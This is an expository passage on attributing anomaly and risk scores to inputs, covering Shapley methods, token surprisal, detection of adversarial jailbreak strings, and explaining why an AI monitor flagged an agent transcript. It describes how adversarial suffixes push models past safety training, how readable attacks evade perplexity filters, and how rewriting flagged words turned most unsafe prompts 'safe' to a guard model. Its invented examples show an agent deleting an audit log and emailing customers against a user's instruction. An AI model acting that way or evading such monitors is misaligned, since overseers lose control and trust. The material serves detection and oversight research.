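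Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, measured the error in simulations where they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. They trained on 2,000 cases at a time, explained 1,000 test cases in all, and recorded the average absolute difference between the estimated and true shares. With three Gaussian inputs and a linear model, the marginal fill worked well for independent inputs, but every other method beat it once the correlation passed 0.05. With ten inputs from a skewed distribution with many extreme values, the errors were:

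| How the program filled in missing inputs | Average error per share |
|---|---|
| Marginal fill | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models | 1.181 |
| Gaussian model after reshaping each input | 0.526 |
| Gaussian model | 0.377 |
| Similar training cases | 0.307 |
| Similar cases if up to three inputs are known, otherwise Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best method cut the error to about a sixth. The combination works because similar cases are easy to find when they have to match on only a few inputs. These errors are distances from the conditional Shapley value, but the marginal fill estimates a different quantity, so its large error doesn't show that it estimates that quantity badly.

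*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* compares many more methods. Its simulations use eight Gaussian inputs, with correlations between neighbours of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and 1,000 training cases. When the inputs were correlated, methods that assumed the right family of distributions were generally the most accurate. The marginal fill was among the least accurate in the linear test. Training a separate regression for each subset of known inputs became more competitive as the correlation rose, and at 0.9 some of these regressions beat neural networks and other models that generate the missing values. Linear regression did well only when the model being explained was linear and had no interactions.

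The simulated data favored the methods that performed best, so the study recommends them only when the distribution is nearly known. That condition is harder to meet in anomaly detection because the known readings may themselves be anomalous.

More recent work asks whether an estimate comes with an honest margin of error. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, builds 95% confidence intervals for an input's importance over a whole dataset. The simulations have five inputs, of which only the first two are correlated, with 500 cases and 60 repetitions. The proportion of intervals that contained the true value was:

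| Correlation | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

The estimates approach the truth as the data grow, but the intervals stay too narrow, so more data doesn't restore 95% coverage. With 60 repetitions, each percentage is uncertain by several points, though the fall at 0.9 is too large to be chance. In another simulation, Gnasso fitted a Gaussian dependence to two inputs that were more closely linked when both were low, and coverage for that pair fell to 80% and 88%. This mismatch matters for anomalies because they often lie at the extremes where the true dependence differs from the fitted one.

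Gnasso also tests a model that uses input 1 and ignores input 2, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Input 1 generates an importance of 4, and the conditional method assigns 1.28 of it, or 32%, to input 2. This share is again r²/2, so the formula for false blame in one anomalous case also describes the credit an unused input gets over a whole dataset.

A value function that includes the density can add another source of spread in the shares. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) examines this with a model that ignores one of two correlated inputs. It reports that the ignored input's shares spread more widely as the correlation rose under RJBShap, a variant that depends directly on the joint density.

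### Tests with known faulty inputs

Studies of estimation error assume that the true Shapley value is the right answer. A reviewer cares more about whether a method finds the fault, and a few benchmarks test this for several families of methods, using faults the researchers created.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated six sensors driven by three hidden variables and fitted principal components to 2,000 normal cases. For each fault size, they generated 3,000 faulty cases by adding a constant to one or two random sensors. When single faults were scored by reconstruction error, repair and the product formula behind the mean fill both beat the separate readings on small faults, and all three methods approached 100% accuracy on large ones. With two faults, the separate readings did best, followed by the product formula and then repair. The product formula beat repair because it multiplies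 by an input's own deviation, which reduces the blame on inputs near their means. The older method of splitting the reconstruction error into squares never found both faulty sensors in more than 7% of cases.

Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, used more varied data. They simulated 100 cases with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs at three levels of correlation, and altered one to three inputs until one of the two detection statistics reached twice its alarm limit. They then divided the average contribution of the altered inputs by that of the others. A ratio of 1 means that the method doesn't distinguish the altered inputs from the others.

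One study compared contribution plots, single-input repair, the squared separate readings, and a method called oMEDA that examines a case's principal components. The separate readings did best in most settings, the exception being the reconstruction error with 100 inputs, where contribution plots and repair were better. Simulated yeast fermentation data gave the same pattern. When the model kept a single component, repair gave every input the same contribution to that component's statistic, so its ratio was always 1.

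Correlation had no significant effect on the ratios, which seems to conflict with formulas that depend on r². This may be because the researchers scaled each fault to reach a fixed score. With correlation r, an isolated fault needs to be only √(1 − r²) times as large as it would with uncorrelated inputs to reach the same D², so the faults shrank as the correlation grew stronger.

These results support scoring each input separately, but only for a narrow kind of fault. Both benchmarks alter readings without letting the change spread to other inputs, and in that case separate scoring puts no blame on the wrong inputs. Fuentes-García and colleagues also push each altered reading further in the direction it already deviated, so their test can't include a sensor stuck at its average, which separate scoring always misses.

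*PARs* (2023) uses a similar design to compare explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. It changes one to three features of normal cases and keeps only the cases that the detector flags. If the changed features are 2 and 6, and a method ranks features 2, 3 and 6 highest, in that order, its hit rate is 50% for the top two places and 100% for the top three. This measure suits a reviewer who works down a list, but it doesn't penalize a method for assigning large shares of the blame to unchanged features further down.

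The ranking of methods changes with the test. On isolated faults, scoring each input separately did worse on average than Takeishi and Kawahara's search for a low score. In the simulations of Nguyen and colleagues, where faults spread, it did much worse than methods that used the graph. No benchmark here compares all the families on both kinds of fault, so none shows which method a reviewer should trust when the kind of fault is unknown.

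### Grouping correlated inputs

If a method can't divide the score reliably between two inputs, it can report them together. Suppose the inputs fall into groups that are independent of one another, such as the pump's temperatures and the voltages of its power supply. D² is then the sum of one score per group. If each group is treated as a single input, every order of the chain rule and both kinds of Shapley value give it exactly its own score. The only ambiguity is in how to divide a group's score among its inputs, so a reviewer can reliably identify which group to inspect but not which input in it failed.

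Aas and colleagues group inputs by Kendall's τ, which is the proportion of pairs of cases in which two inputs move together minus the proportion in which they move in opposite directions. Their program merges the most strongly related inputs step by step, treating strong negative and positive relations alike. It does this once, on the training data, so every case has the same groups.

In a model of mortgage default, 28 measures of customers' accounts were sorted into 12 groups, and the shares within each group were added up. A group can matter even when none of its members ranks near the top, because correlated inputs split the credit. Grouping doesn't fix a poor estimate, though. For one customer, the conditional method attributed the largest increase in risk to the same group to which the marginal method attributed the largest decrease.

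A group's share can be computed by adding its members' separate shares or by letting the group enter the order as one player, as in *groupShapley* (2021). The two procedures give the same result for mean-fill Shapley values of D², but not for subset-density values. For example, if a pump's motor reads 2, its bearing and oil read 0, and every correlation is 0.9, the separate subset-density shares are 17.4 for the motor and 4.9 each for the bearing and the oil, which together get 9.7. If the bearing and oil enter as one player, they get 11.6 and the motor gets 15.6. A report should therefore state which procedure produced a group's share.

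Gnasso recommends grouping inputs once their correlation reaches about 0.9. At that correlation, subset-density Shapley puts 40% of the score on the wrong input, by the r²/2 formula. To keep that share to at most 10%, a reviewer would have to group inputs whose correlation is about 0.45 or higher, which in many datasets would leave only a few large groups.

Grouping inputs may also help with repairs. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) warns that strong correlation breaks a condition that sparse repair needs to pick the right inputs. The repair can then pick a healthy input that closely tracks the faulty one instead of the faulty input itself.

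### Reporting the interaction separately

Another option keeps the inputs separate and reports the joint part J as its own item, instead of splitting it evenly as subset-density Shapley does:

| Item | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Motor alone | 4 | 16 |
| Bearing alone | 0 | 12.96 |
| Joint part | 17.05 | −12.96 |
| Total | 21.05 | 16 |

In Example A, the reviewer sees that most of the score comes from a disagreement between two unremarkable readings. In Example B, both readings are extreme, and the negative joint part shows that one largely repeats the other. When a fault is isolated, this breakdown assigns none of the score to the innocent input and a fraction r² of it to the joint part. When a fault spreads, the innocent input still gets a fraction r² of the score, but the joint part cancels it exactly, so the reviewer knows not to count it as a second fault.

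The joint part still depends on the value function. *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates this with the function x + xy. As the correlation between x and y rises, the measured interaction shrinks and the separate effects grow, even though the function still contains xy. For the pumps, the joint parts under the mean fill are the mixed terms of the sum over pairs, which differ from J.

The number of interactions to report also grows with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs, and with subset densities the pairs alone don't account for the whole score. For the pump with the oil thermometer, the motor's own score is 4, its joint parts with the bearing and the oil are 17.05 each, and a three-way term of −10.96 removes the amount counted in both pairs. Reporting interactions separately is therefore practical for a pair or small group a reviewer has already singled out, but not for every combination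 of a long list of inputs.

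## Word-by-word surprise in text

A language model scores text using the chain rule of probability. A passage is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the passage's anomaly score is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

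With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9. Many detectors divide a passage's total surprise by its number of tokens, so that long passages don't score high just for their length. Perplexity, another common score, is e raised to the power of this average.

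The model computes all the surprisals in one pass, but they are the terms for only one order, the direction of reading.

### Effects of the reading order

The example here is an invented maintenance note: "The pump was off all night. Engineer Schwarzenegger found the motor running. Schwarzenegger wrote the report." The surprisals below are also invented, but plausible.

| Text | Tokens | Surprisal (nats) |
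|---|---|---|
| The pump was | 3 | 6.0 |
| off | 1 | 2.5 |
| all night | 2 | 4.0 |
| full stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 1 | 5.0 |
| Schwar | 1 | 9.0 |
| zen | 1 | 0.2 |
| egger | 1 | 0.1 |
| found the motor | 3 | 7.0 |
| running | 1 | 6.0 |
| full stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| Schwar | 1 | 1.5 |
| zenegger | 2 | 0.0 |
| wrote the report, with full stop | 4 | 6.0 |
| Total | 23 | 48.3 |

The name has a total surprisal of 9.3 nats at its first mention, and 9.0 of these come from its first piece, "Schwar". The remaining pieces are almost certain after "Schwar", so they look normal. If the model had never encountered the name, the later pieces would have high surprisal too.

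The second mention has a surprisal of only 1.5 because the model can copy the name from earlier in the note. This prevents double counting, as the chain rule did for the two hot temperatures in Example B, but it assigns nearly all of the score to the first occurrence. If somebody typed a false name ten times, a reviewer who looked only at high surprisals would find it once. A harmless early copy of a string also lowers the surprisal of a later, harmful copy.

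The word "running" has a surprise of 6.0 because it contradicts "off". If the pump really was on all night, the false word is "off", which scores only 2.5 because nothing before it contradicted it. The same thing happens in Example A, where two readings disagree and the later one gets the high score.

Rescoring the note with a different word shows the other explanation. Suppose "on" would have a surprisal of 2.0 and "running" would then have a surprisal of 1.0, with everything else unchanged. Replacing "off" with "on" lowers the total by 5.5. Replacing "running" with "cold", which has a surprisal of 2.0, lowers it by 4.0. Either replacement removes most of the contradiction, although only "running" had a high surprisal in the original note.

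Some methods score a token using the text on both sides of it. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) shows a language model a sentence with one word blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and measures the word's surprisal in the second copy. *ADALog* (2025) looks for anomalies in computer logs with a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones around them. These scores could catch the false "off", but they treat every token as if it came last, as Hawkins's terms do, so they don't add up to the score of the passage. Hiding one piece of a name at a time also makes every piece look normal, because the model can predict it from the other pieces. *ADALog* reports that hiding a moderate share of the tokens at once separates anomalies better than hiding them one by one.

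### Evidence from real text

Studies of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model, confirm the pattern for names. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used model answers in which annotators had marked the unsupported stretches. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. With all four models, the best signals reached nearly 0.8 for the first token of a marked stretch but barely beat guessing for later tokens, although the typical stretch was six to eight tokens long. The strongest signal was entropy, the average surprisal of the next token under the model's predicted probabilities. The first-token result varied a lot between answers.

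*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to explain Obama and answers "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The model's confidence is near zero up to "Harry Potter" and then rises, so averaging over the whole title hides the error. This effect is stronger for longer names. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) found that on short factual questions, confidence in the first meaningful token of one answer predicted errors at least as well as agreement among ten sampled answers.

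High surprisal at the start of a sentence isn't always suspicious. *HalluEntity* (2025) finds that models are less confident about the first few words of any sentence and overconfident later. One method it tests passes uncertainty forward from earlier tokens to later tokens that depend on them. This catches more errors late in a sentence, but it can also wrongly penalize correct names there.

Repetition affects surprisal just as strongly. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) found surprisals near zero when a model processed a text a second time. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined tokens that models predicted well even though the preceding words were rare in the training data. In 61% of these cases, the same pair of tokens had appeared earlier in the document, compared with 11% elsewhere.

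Reviewers also have to choose which stretch of text counts as one input. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, point out that tokens often don't line up with words, and they ask researchers to state their units. A word's share of the total score is the sum of its tokens' surprise, not the average, and the two can rank words differently. The sum for "Schwarzenegger" is 9.3, the highest of any word in the note, but its average per token is 3.1, below "Engineer" and "running".

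Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, shows the importance of the unit on a larger scale. The study uses simulated records of office workers, some of whom misuse their access. The text for each day starts with a profile of the worker and continues with that day's activity, and the anomaly score is the average surprisal. Since the score is an average over tokens, it splits exactly into a profile part and an activity part. The average AUROC for telling an insider's days of misuse from the same person's normal days was:

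| Tokens scored | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.523 |
| Activity only | 0.851 |

The profile tokens added little except noise, but leaving them out of the score doesn't remove their influence. When Angdembay gave each day of misuse another worker's profile and kept the activity the same, the surprisal of the activity tokens rose by an average of 0.15 nats each. So some of the surprisal caused by the profile change showed up in the activity tokens.

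### Dividing by a background model

Some text, such as a rare name, is surprising in any context, so a common correction compares two models. The first is trained on normal cases, and the second, called the background model, has learned only general patterns. The corrected score of a token is its surprisal under the first model minus its surprisal under the second. The sum of these scores over the passage is the logarithm of the ratio of the background model's likelihood to the first model's.

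Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed the idea for DNA. They trained a model on known classes of bacteria and tried to flag sequences from new ones. The plain likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.626 because it depended heavily on the proportion of G and C in a sequence. For the background model, they trained the same kind of network on sequences with letters replaced at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroyed the specific patterns but kept the overall mix of letters, and the likelihood ratio detected new bacteria much better.

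The correction rests on two assumptions. Both models must predict the background equally well, so that it cancels, and the first model must make sharper predictions for the patterns that matter. The maintenance note shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the first model learned from maintenance notes, which usually say "technician", and that the background model learned from general text. The surprisals are again invented:

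| Token | Maintenance model | General model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Schwar (first mention) | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| running | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The surprise from the rare name nearly cancels, as intended. But most of the surprise from the contradiction cancels too, because a general model also assigns a low probability to a motor running when its pump is off. The largest remaining difference comes from a harmless word choice.

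The choice of background model has changed over time. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) trained one on dialogue with randomly substituted words. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the model from before it was fine-tuned, or trained further, on the normal data. It reports much better results than an earlier study that did the same with GPT-2, a small model. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text described in *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), also divides one model's perplexity by a figure that depends on a second model.

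Fine-tuning can break the first assumption. In Angdembay's experiment, swapping the profile raised the fine-tuned model's surprisals but barely changed the original model's. Subtracting the original model's surprisals would therefore leave nearly the whole profile effect in the score.

### Smoothing over neighbouring tokens

The surprisal of individual tokens varies a lot even in ordinary text. The other usual correction replaces each token's score with an average over its neighbours, assuming that unusual text spans several consecutive tokens.

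Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, use smoothing to find the machine-written parts of a document. They score tokens using log-probabilities and subtract the expected score under the model at that point, which removes predictable uncertainty. For example, each digit of a random serial number has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, but the expected surprisal is also 2.3, so the difference is 0.

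Their method assumes that the average score differs between human and machine text and that the author rarely changes from one token to the next. Near a change of author, averaging over neighboring tokens mixes the two authors' scores. For a token with three more tokens by the same author before the boundary, a plain average over 15 tokens gives 27% of its weight to the other author's tokens. Giving nearer tokens more weight reduces this to 16%. The method can also choose the window width for each token, using the widest window whose result is consistent with those of the narrower ones.

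In one test, Lu and colleagues kept the opening sentences of each eight-sentence block of human text and had a language model write the rest. They used 100 texts of each type. The median AUROC for telling machine tokens from human ones was:

| Token score | Stories | News | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed | 0.600 | 0.563 | 0.537 |
| Plain average over 15 tokens | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.735 |
| Weighted average over 15 tokens | 0.908 | 0.868 | 0.766 |
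| Weighted average, width chosen for each token | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

A few dozen tokens together provide a lot of evidence about their author, though a single token provides almost none. With two-sentence blocks, the weighted averages reached only 0.68 to 0.77. On 1,445 real documents that volunteers wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, the method reached 0.765, compared with 0.703 for the best competitor.

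Other researchers try to locate the boundaries directly by searching for points where the average score changes. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) finds that the standard version of this search performs poorly when some scores vary more than others. *LA-CPD* (2026) states that it is still difficult to tell a real change of author from ordinary fluctuation when the number of changes is unknown.

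Smoothing works less well for a single odd word. In the maintenance note, a plain average over three tokens gives "Engineer" 4.8 and "Schwar" 4.7, so the ordinary word before the name scores slightly higher than the name.

### Adversarial strings in prompts

An adversarial string is text that an attacker adds to a request to make a language model ignore its safety training. Early automated attacks produced gibberish. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, located such strings by assuming that their tokens are drawn uniformly at random from all printable tokens. If there are 50,000 printable tokens, each has a surprise of 10.8 nats under this assumption. Comparing that with the token's surprise under a language model gives a true risk score, because the random-draw assumption is a model of adversarial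 text.

The method labels every token as normal or adversarial and adds a penalty of 20 nats whenever the label changes. With the default settings, it flags a string at the end of a prompt when the string's total surprisal exceeds 9.8 nats times its number of tokens by more than 20 nats. Flagging one rare word in the middle requires two label changes, so a surprisal of 15 nats isn't enough. The method also ignores the first token of the prompt, which it would otherwise often flag because no text comes before it.

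On 107 prompts with adversarial strings and 107 without, the method classified every prompt correctly. With the smallest GPT-2 model, it found 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it flagged were adversarial.

Newer attacks produce readable strings, which violates the assumption that attack tokens are random. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter caught gibberish extremely well but did poorly against readable attacks. It also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms because they have high perplexity too. Catching a readable attack may require a monitor that judges the request in the text.

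In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for a lasting shift instead of a high average. They compare the entropy at each token with the typical entropy of the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. They keep a running sum of the deviations, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. The last reset before the alarm marks the estimated start of the adversarial string.

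They tested this on 1,012 attacks from five methods and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities, so whole-prompt perplexity could not separate the two groups (AUROC 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B). The best windowed average reached 0.77 and the running sum 0.88. Replacing entropy with surprisal in the running sum raised its AUROC to 0.92, so the gain came mainly from accumulating evidence.

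Of the prompts that the running sum flagged, 79.6% were attacks in which the first flag fell inside the adversarial string, and the rest were harmless prompts. For the windowed averages, the share was 17% to 46%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which doesn't give full credit to a window that starts before the string and ends inside it. But a one-token window reached only 46%, even though it can't straddle the boundary. The tests put every string at the end of the prompt, so they don't show whether the method can find where a string in the middle ends. The running sum may stay high well into the normal text that follows.

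### Unusual log entries

A language model trained on normal computer logs can score new entries. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025) flags a token in the logs of vehicle control units if it isn't among the model's top guesses or if its perplexity exceeds a threshold.

In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) score whole log entries by their perplexity given the entries before them. They tested a small model on ten simulated attack campaigns with 3.2 million entries, of which 5.7% belonged to attacks. Smoothing the scores over neighbouring entries improved detection in every campaign and raised the average AUROC from 0.889 to 0.929. The smoothing assumes that attack entries come in bursts, as they tend to in these data. If an intruder spread the same actions over several weeks, much of that signal would be lost among normal entries.

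The 0.929 average is also too high. In one campaign, the attack entries looked more normal than the harmless ones, and the researchers reversed the score, which turned an AUROC of 0.254 into 0.746. An operator who doesn't yet know which entries are attacks wouldn't know to reverse the score. Without the reversal, the average is 0.88.

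## Why an AI monitor flagged a transcript

A transcript records what an AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent, received, wrote and did. An agent carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a database or an email program. A monitor scores the transcript for signs of harm and flags it for a human reviewer when the score passes a threshold. An attribution method explains the flag by dividing the score among spans, which are stretches of the transcript such as a sentence, a message or a tool call. The score measures risk, so it should rise only with evidence of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, unlike token surprisal, which rises with any kind of rarity.

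### How monitors produce a score

Many monitors are language models with written instructions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instructs the model to write down its thoughts, summarise its conclusion and finish with a score from 0 to 100 for how suspicious the agent's behaviour is. If the score S is a probability in percent, its log-odds are ln [S / (100 − S)], which is 2.0 for a score of 88 and −3.9 for a score of 2. A one-point change in the score shifts the log-odds most near 0 and 100. Moving from 50 to 51 adds 0.04, but moving from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. The model may give the same transcript 98 on one try and 99 on the next, so a program should average several answers before it attributes a difference to a span.

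Other monitors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters, takes up to 512 tokens at once and classifies them in one pass. Its score has no separate term for each span, so finding out what a span contributed usually requires changing the text and scoring it again.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a classifier that hides some of the words in a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. Its score is the log-likelihood ratio between the two predictions. By default it hides only 15% of the words at a time, so it predicts each word mostly from the words around it. The word scores are therefore closer to Hawkins's terms, which treat every input as if it came last, than to a chain-rule split.

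The third type of monitor, a linear probe, works on a language model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes at each token. A probe that averages over the transcript has the score

score = (1/T) Σₜ θ · aₜ

Here T is the number of tokens, aₜ is the list of activations at token t, and θ is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. The sum splits exactly into one share per token, θ · aₜ / T. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these token scores to draw heat maps.

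Probes can also combine the token scores in other ways, and the choice changes how the total is divided among the tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the highest token score, the score of the last token, the highest average over a sliding window, and weighted averages whose weights depend on the text. Suppose that ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token transcript score 5 and the rest score −1. The plain average is −0.94, while the highest score and the highest ten-token average are both 5. The sliding window has the advantage of identifying a whole phrase. A probe that uses only the last token assigns the entire score to that token, so the reviewer can't see which passage raised it.

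Even an exact split of an average score across tokens can mislead, because each token's activation also reflects the text before it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the last token's activation can serve as a summary of everything that came before. To avoid this problem when measuring how strongly tokens express a concept, *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) takes its comparison tokens only from texts that lack the concept entirely, since in other texts the concept affects the activations of neighbouring tokens.

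Suppose an agent deletes a company's audit log and then writes "Done." The word "Done" may get a high probe score because its activation still carries information about the deletion. Its share is exactly what it adds to the total score, but the evidence came from the tool call. Subtracting only the tool call's own shares from the total would therefore understate the call's effect. To measure the full effect, a program has to remove the call and recompute the activations of all later tokens.

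### Running log-odds

For a monitor that scores whole transcripts, the chain rule gives a division in reading order. Let the spans be s₁ to sₖ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the transcript is bad after t spans are

odds after t spans = prior odds × p(s₁, …, sₜ | bad) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | normal)

The chain rule turns each joint probability into a product with one factor per span. If Lₜ is the log-odds after t spans, taking logarithms gives

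Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + ln [p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, bad) / p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, normal)]

Each span's share is its log-likelihood ratio given all the earlier text. The shares add up to Lₖ − L₀, the final log-odds minus the log-odds before the monitor had any text.

Lek and colleagues use the same split with two spans, the user's prompt and the model's response. They score the response given the prompt, so that a harmful question doesn't make a harmless answer look bad. In a test of how much the prompt affects the verdict on the response, the verdict changed in 6% of cases for their model and in about 30% for several other guard models, which were in effect attributing the prompt's harm to the response.

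Most monitors don't report conditional likelihoods. A program can still get a running score by giving the monitor the first span, then the first two, and so on, and subtracting each log-odds from the next. These differences add up to the total for any monitor, because the intermediate values cancel. They are likelihood ratios only if the monitor's probabilities are consistent with each other. One check is to average the monitor's probability after each span over a representative mix of good and bad transcripts. The average should stay the same from span to span. If it rises with length, later spans are getting higher scores because of their position.

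Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guard models 10% at a time. Most models' estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more smoothly. In a request that mentioned credit card details, moving that phrase could reverse the verdict. A jump is correct if a single phrase is decisive, although Lek and colleagues consider the smooth rise a strength. The score is wrong if it jumps at a phrase and stays high after later words show that the request is harmless.

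Some methods look for the biggest change in a running score. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives each step of a failed agent run a reward and picks the step where the running total drops most. This is the step with the lowest reward, so the running total makes the drop easier to see but adds no information.

### Repeated and complementary evidence

Two invented transcripts show how much the division depends on the method. In the first, an agent deletes an audit log and later mentions the deletion in its summary. In the second, a user tells an agent not to email customers, and the agent emails them anyway. The monitor raises an alarm when the log-odds are above 0, and it gives these scores:

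| Spans present | Audit log: log-odds | Probability | Email: log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 2% | −4 | 2% |
| Earlier span only | +2 | 88% | −3 | 5% |
| Later span only | +2 | 88% | −3 | 5% |
| Both | +2.5 | 92% | +2 | 88% |

The evidence in the audit-log transcript is repeated, since either span alone raises the alarm. The evidence in the email transcript is complementary, since a ban on emails and an email to customers are both ordinary until they appear together. There are 6.5 units to divide in the audit-log transcript and 6 in the email transcript. The methods divide them as follows, with the earlier span first:

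| Method | Audit log | Sum | Email | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each span alone | (6, 6) | 12 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Reading order | (6, 0.5) | 6.5 | (1, 5) | 6 |
| Removing one span | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (5, 5) | 10 |
| Shapley value | (3.25, 3.25) | 6.5 | (3, 3) | 6 |

The joint part is the total minus the two separate contributions. For the audit log it is −5.5, negative as for the pump in Example B, where the bearing reading repeated the motor's deviation. For the email it is +4, positive as for the pump in Example A, where two unremarkable readings were inconsistent with each other.

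Attributing the score in reading order gives sensible answers in both transcripts because of the order of events. The deletion gets 6 units and the honest summary gets 0.5, while the forbidden email gets 5 and the user's instruction gets 1. If the agent had announced the deletion before carrying it out, the announcement would get 6 and the deletion 0.5.

Removing one span at a time works well for the email transcript, where removing either span lowers the log-odds to −3 and clears the alarm. In the audit-log transcript, this method makes each span seem almost irrelevant because the other is enough to trigger the alarm. With ten copies of the same evidence, every copy could get a score near zero.

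The Shapley value, which averages a span's contribution over all orders of adding the spans, gives each span half of the total in both transcripts. If the user's instruction is innocent, half of the score is wrongly assigned to it. Each span's share is also nearly the same in the two transcripts (3.25 and 3), so a reviewer can't tell from the shares whether one span would have been enough or both were necessary. The reviewer can tell from each span's score on its own and how much the total falls when that span is removed. Repeated evidence has high individual scores and small falls, and complementary evidence has the reverse.

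*TracLLM* (2025) looks for the texts in a long context that led to a language model's answer. It proves that every important text gets a positive Shapley value, whether any one of them is enough to produce the answer or all of them are necessary. If one is enough, a text gets credit when it is added first, and if all are necessary, when it is added last. Removing a span measures only its effect when added last, as *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out, so removal misses important texts that duplicate one another.

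Computing exact Shapley values for a transcript with 20 spans requires scoring about a million versions of it, while reading order and removal each require 21. *SCAR* (2025), which divides a reward score among the parts of a text, reduces the computation in two ways. It merges tokens into larger units such as phrases or sentences, and uses the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for inputs that belong to groups.

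### Deleting, masking and resampling

These calculations assume that the monitor can score a transcript without one of its spans. In practice, something has to replace the span, and every replacement makes the transcript odd.

Deleting the span is simplest. If the program deletes the tool call that removed the audit log, the tool's reply still confirms the removal, so the call seems unimportant. Treating a call and its reply as one span solves this problem. Deletion also changes the facts, because without the user's instruction, the email transcript is one in which nobody forbade the email. A value function should instead give the score when the instruction is unknown, since there might have been one. Deletion is therefore closer to repairing the transcript than to treating an input as missing.

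Masking replaces the span with a fixed placeholder, much as the mean fill replaces a reading with its average. Ordinary transcripts don't contain such gaps, so a monitor may react to the placeholder itself. LLaDA-Guard avoids this problem because it was trained to fill in hidden words. Lek and colleagues use it to find the words most responsible for an unsafe verdict. They hide one word at a time and rank the words by their effect on the score, then let the model replace the top-ranked words until a different guard model judges the request safe. On average, 60.7% of unsafe prompts became safe this way, and hiding words located the harmful ones better than the attention weights of other guard models did. These results support the ranking, although the success rate also depends on how well the model writes replacements.

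Like the conditional fill, resampling replaces the span with another that the agent could plausibly have written at that point. The program can keep the later text or regenerate it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the assistant's messages and replays the recorded user messages, so a user may thank the assistant for something it no longer said. Regenerating all the later text gives a consistent transcript. However, it measures how the span affected what the agent did next, which is the wrong quantity for a reviewer who wants to know what the monitor reacted to.

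Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice matters in *Thought Anchors*. They examined 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a language model that writes out its steps before answering. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it, then compared the final answers.

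A replacement sentence often means the same as the original, which makes the original look unimportant. The researchers therefore counted only replacements that a sentence-comparison program judged to have a different meaning. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that a removed idea can return later in the reasoning, so the paper also measures the effect when the idea is absent from the whole text.

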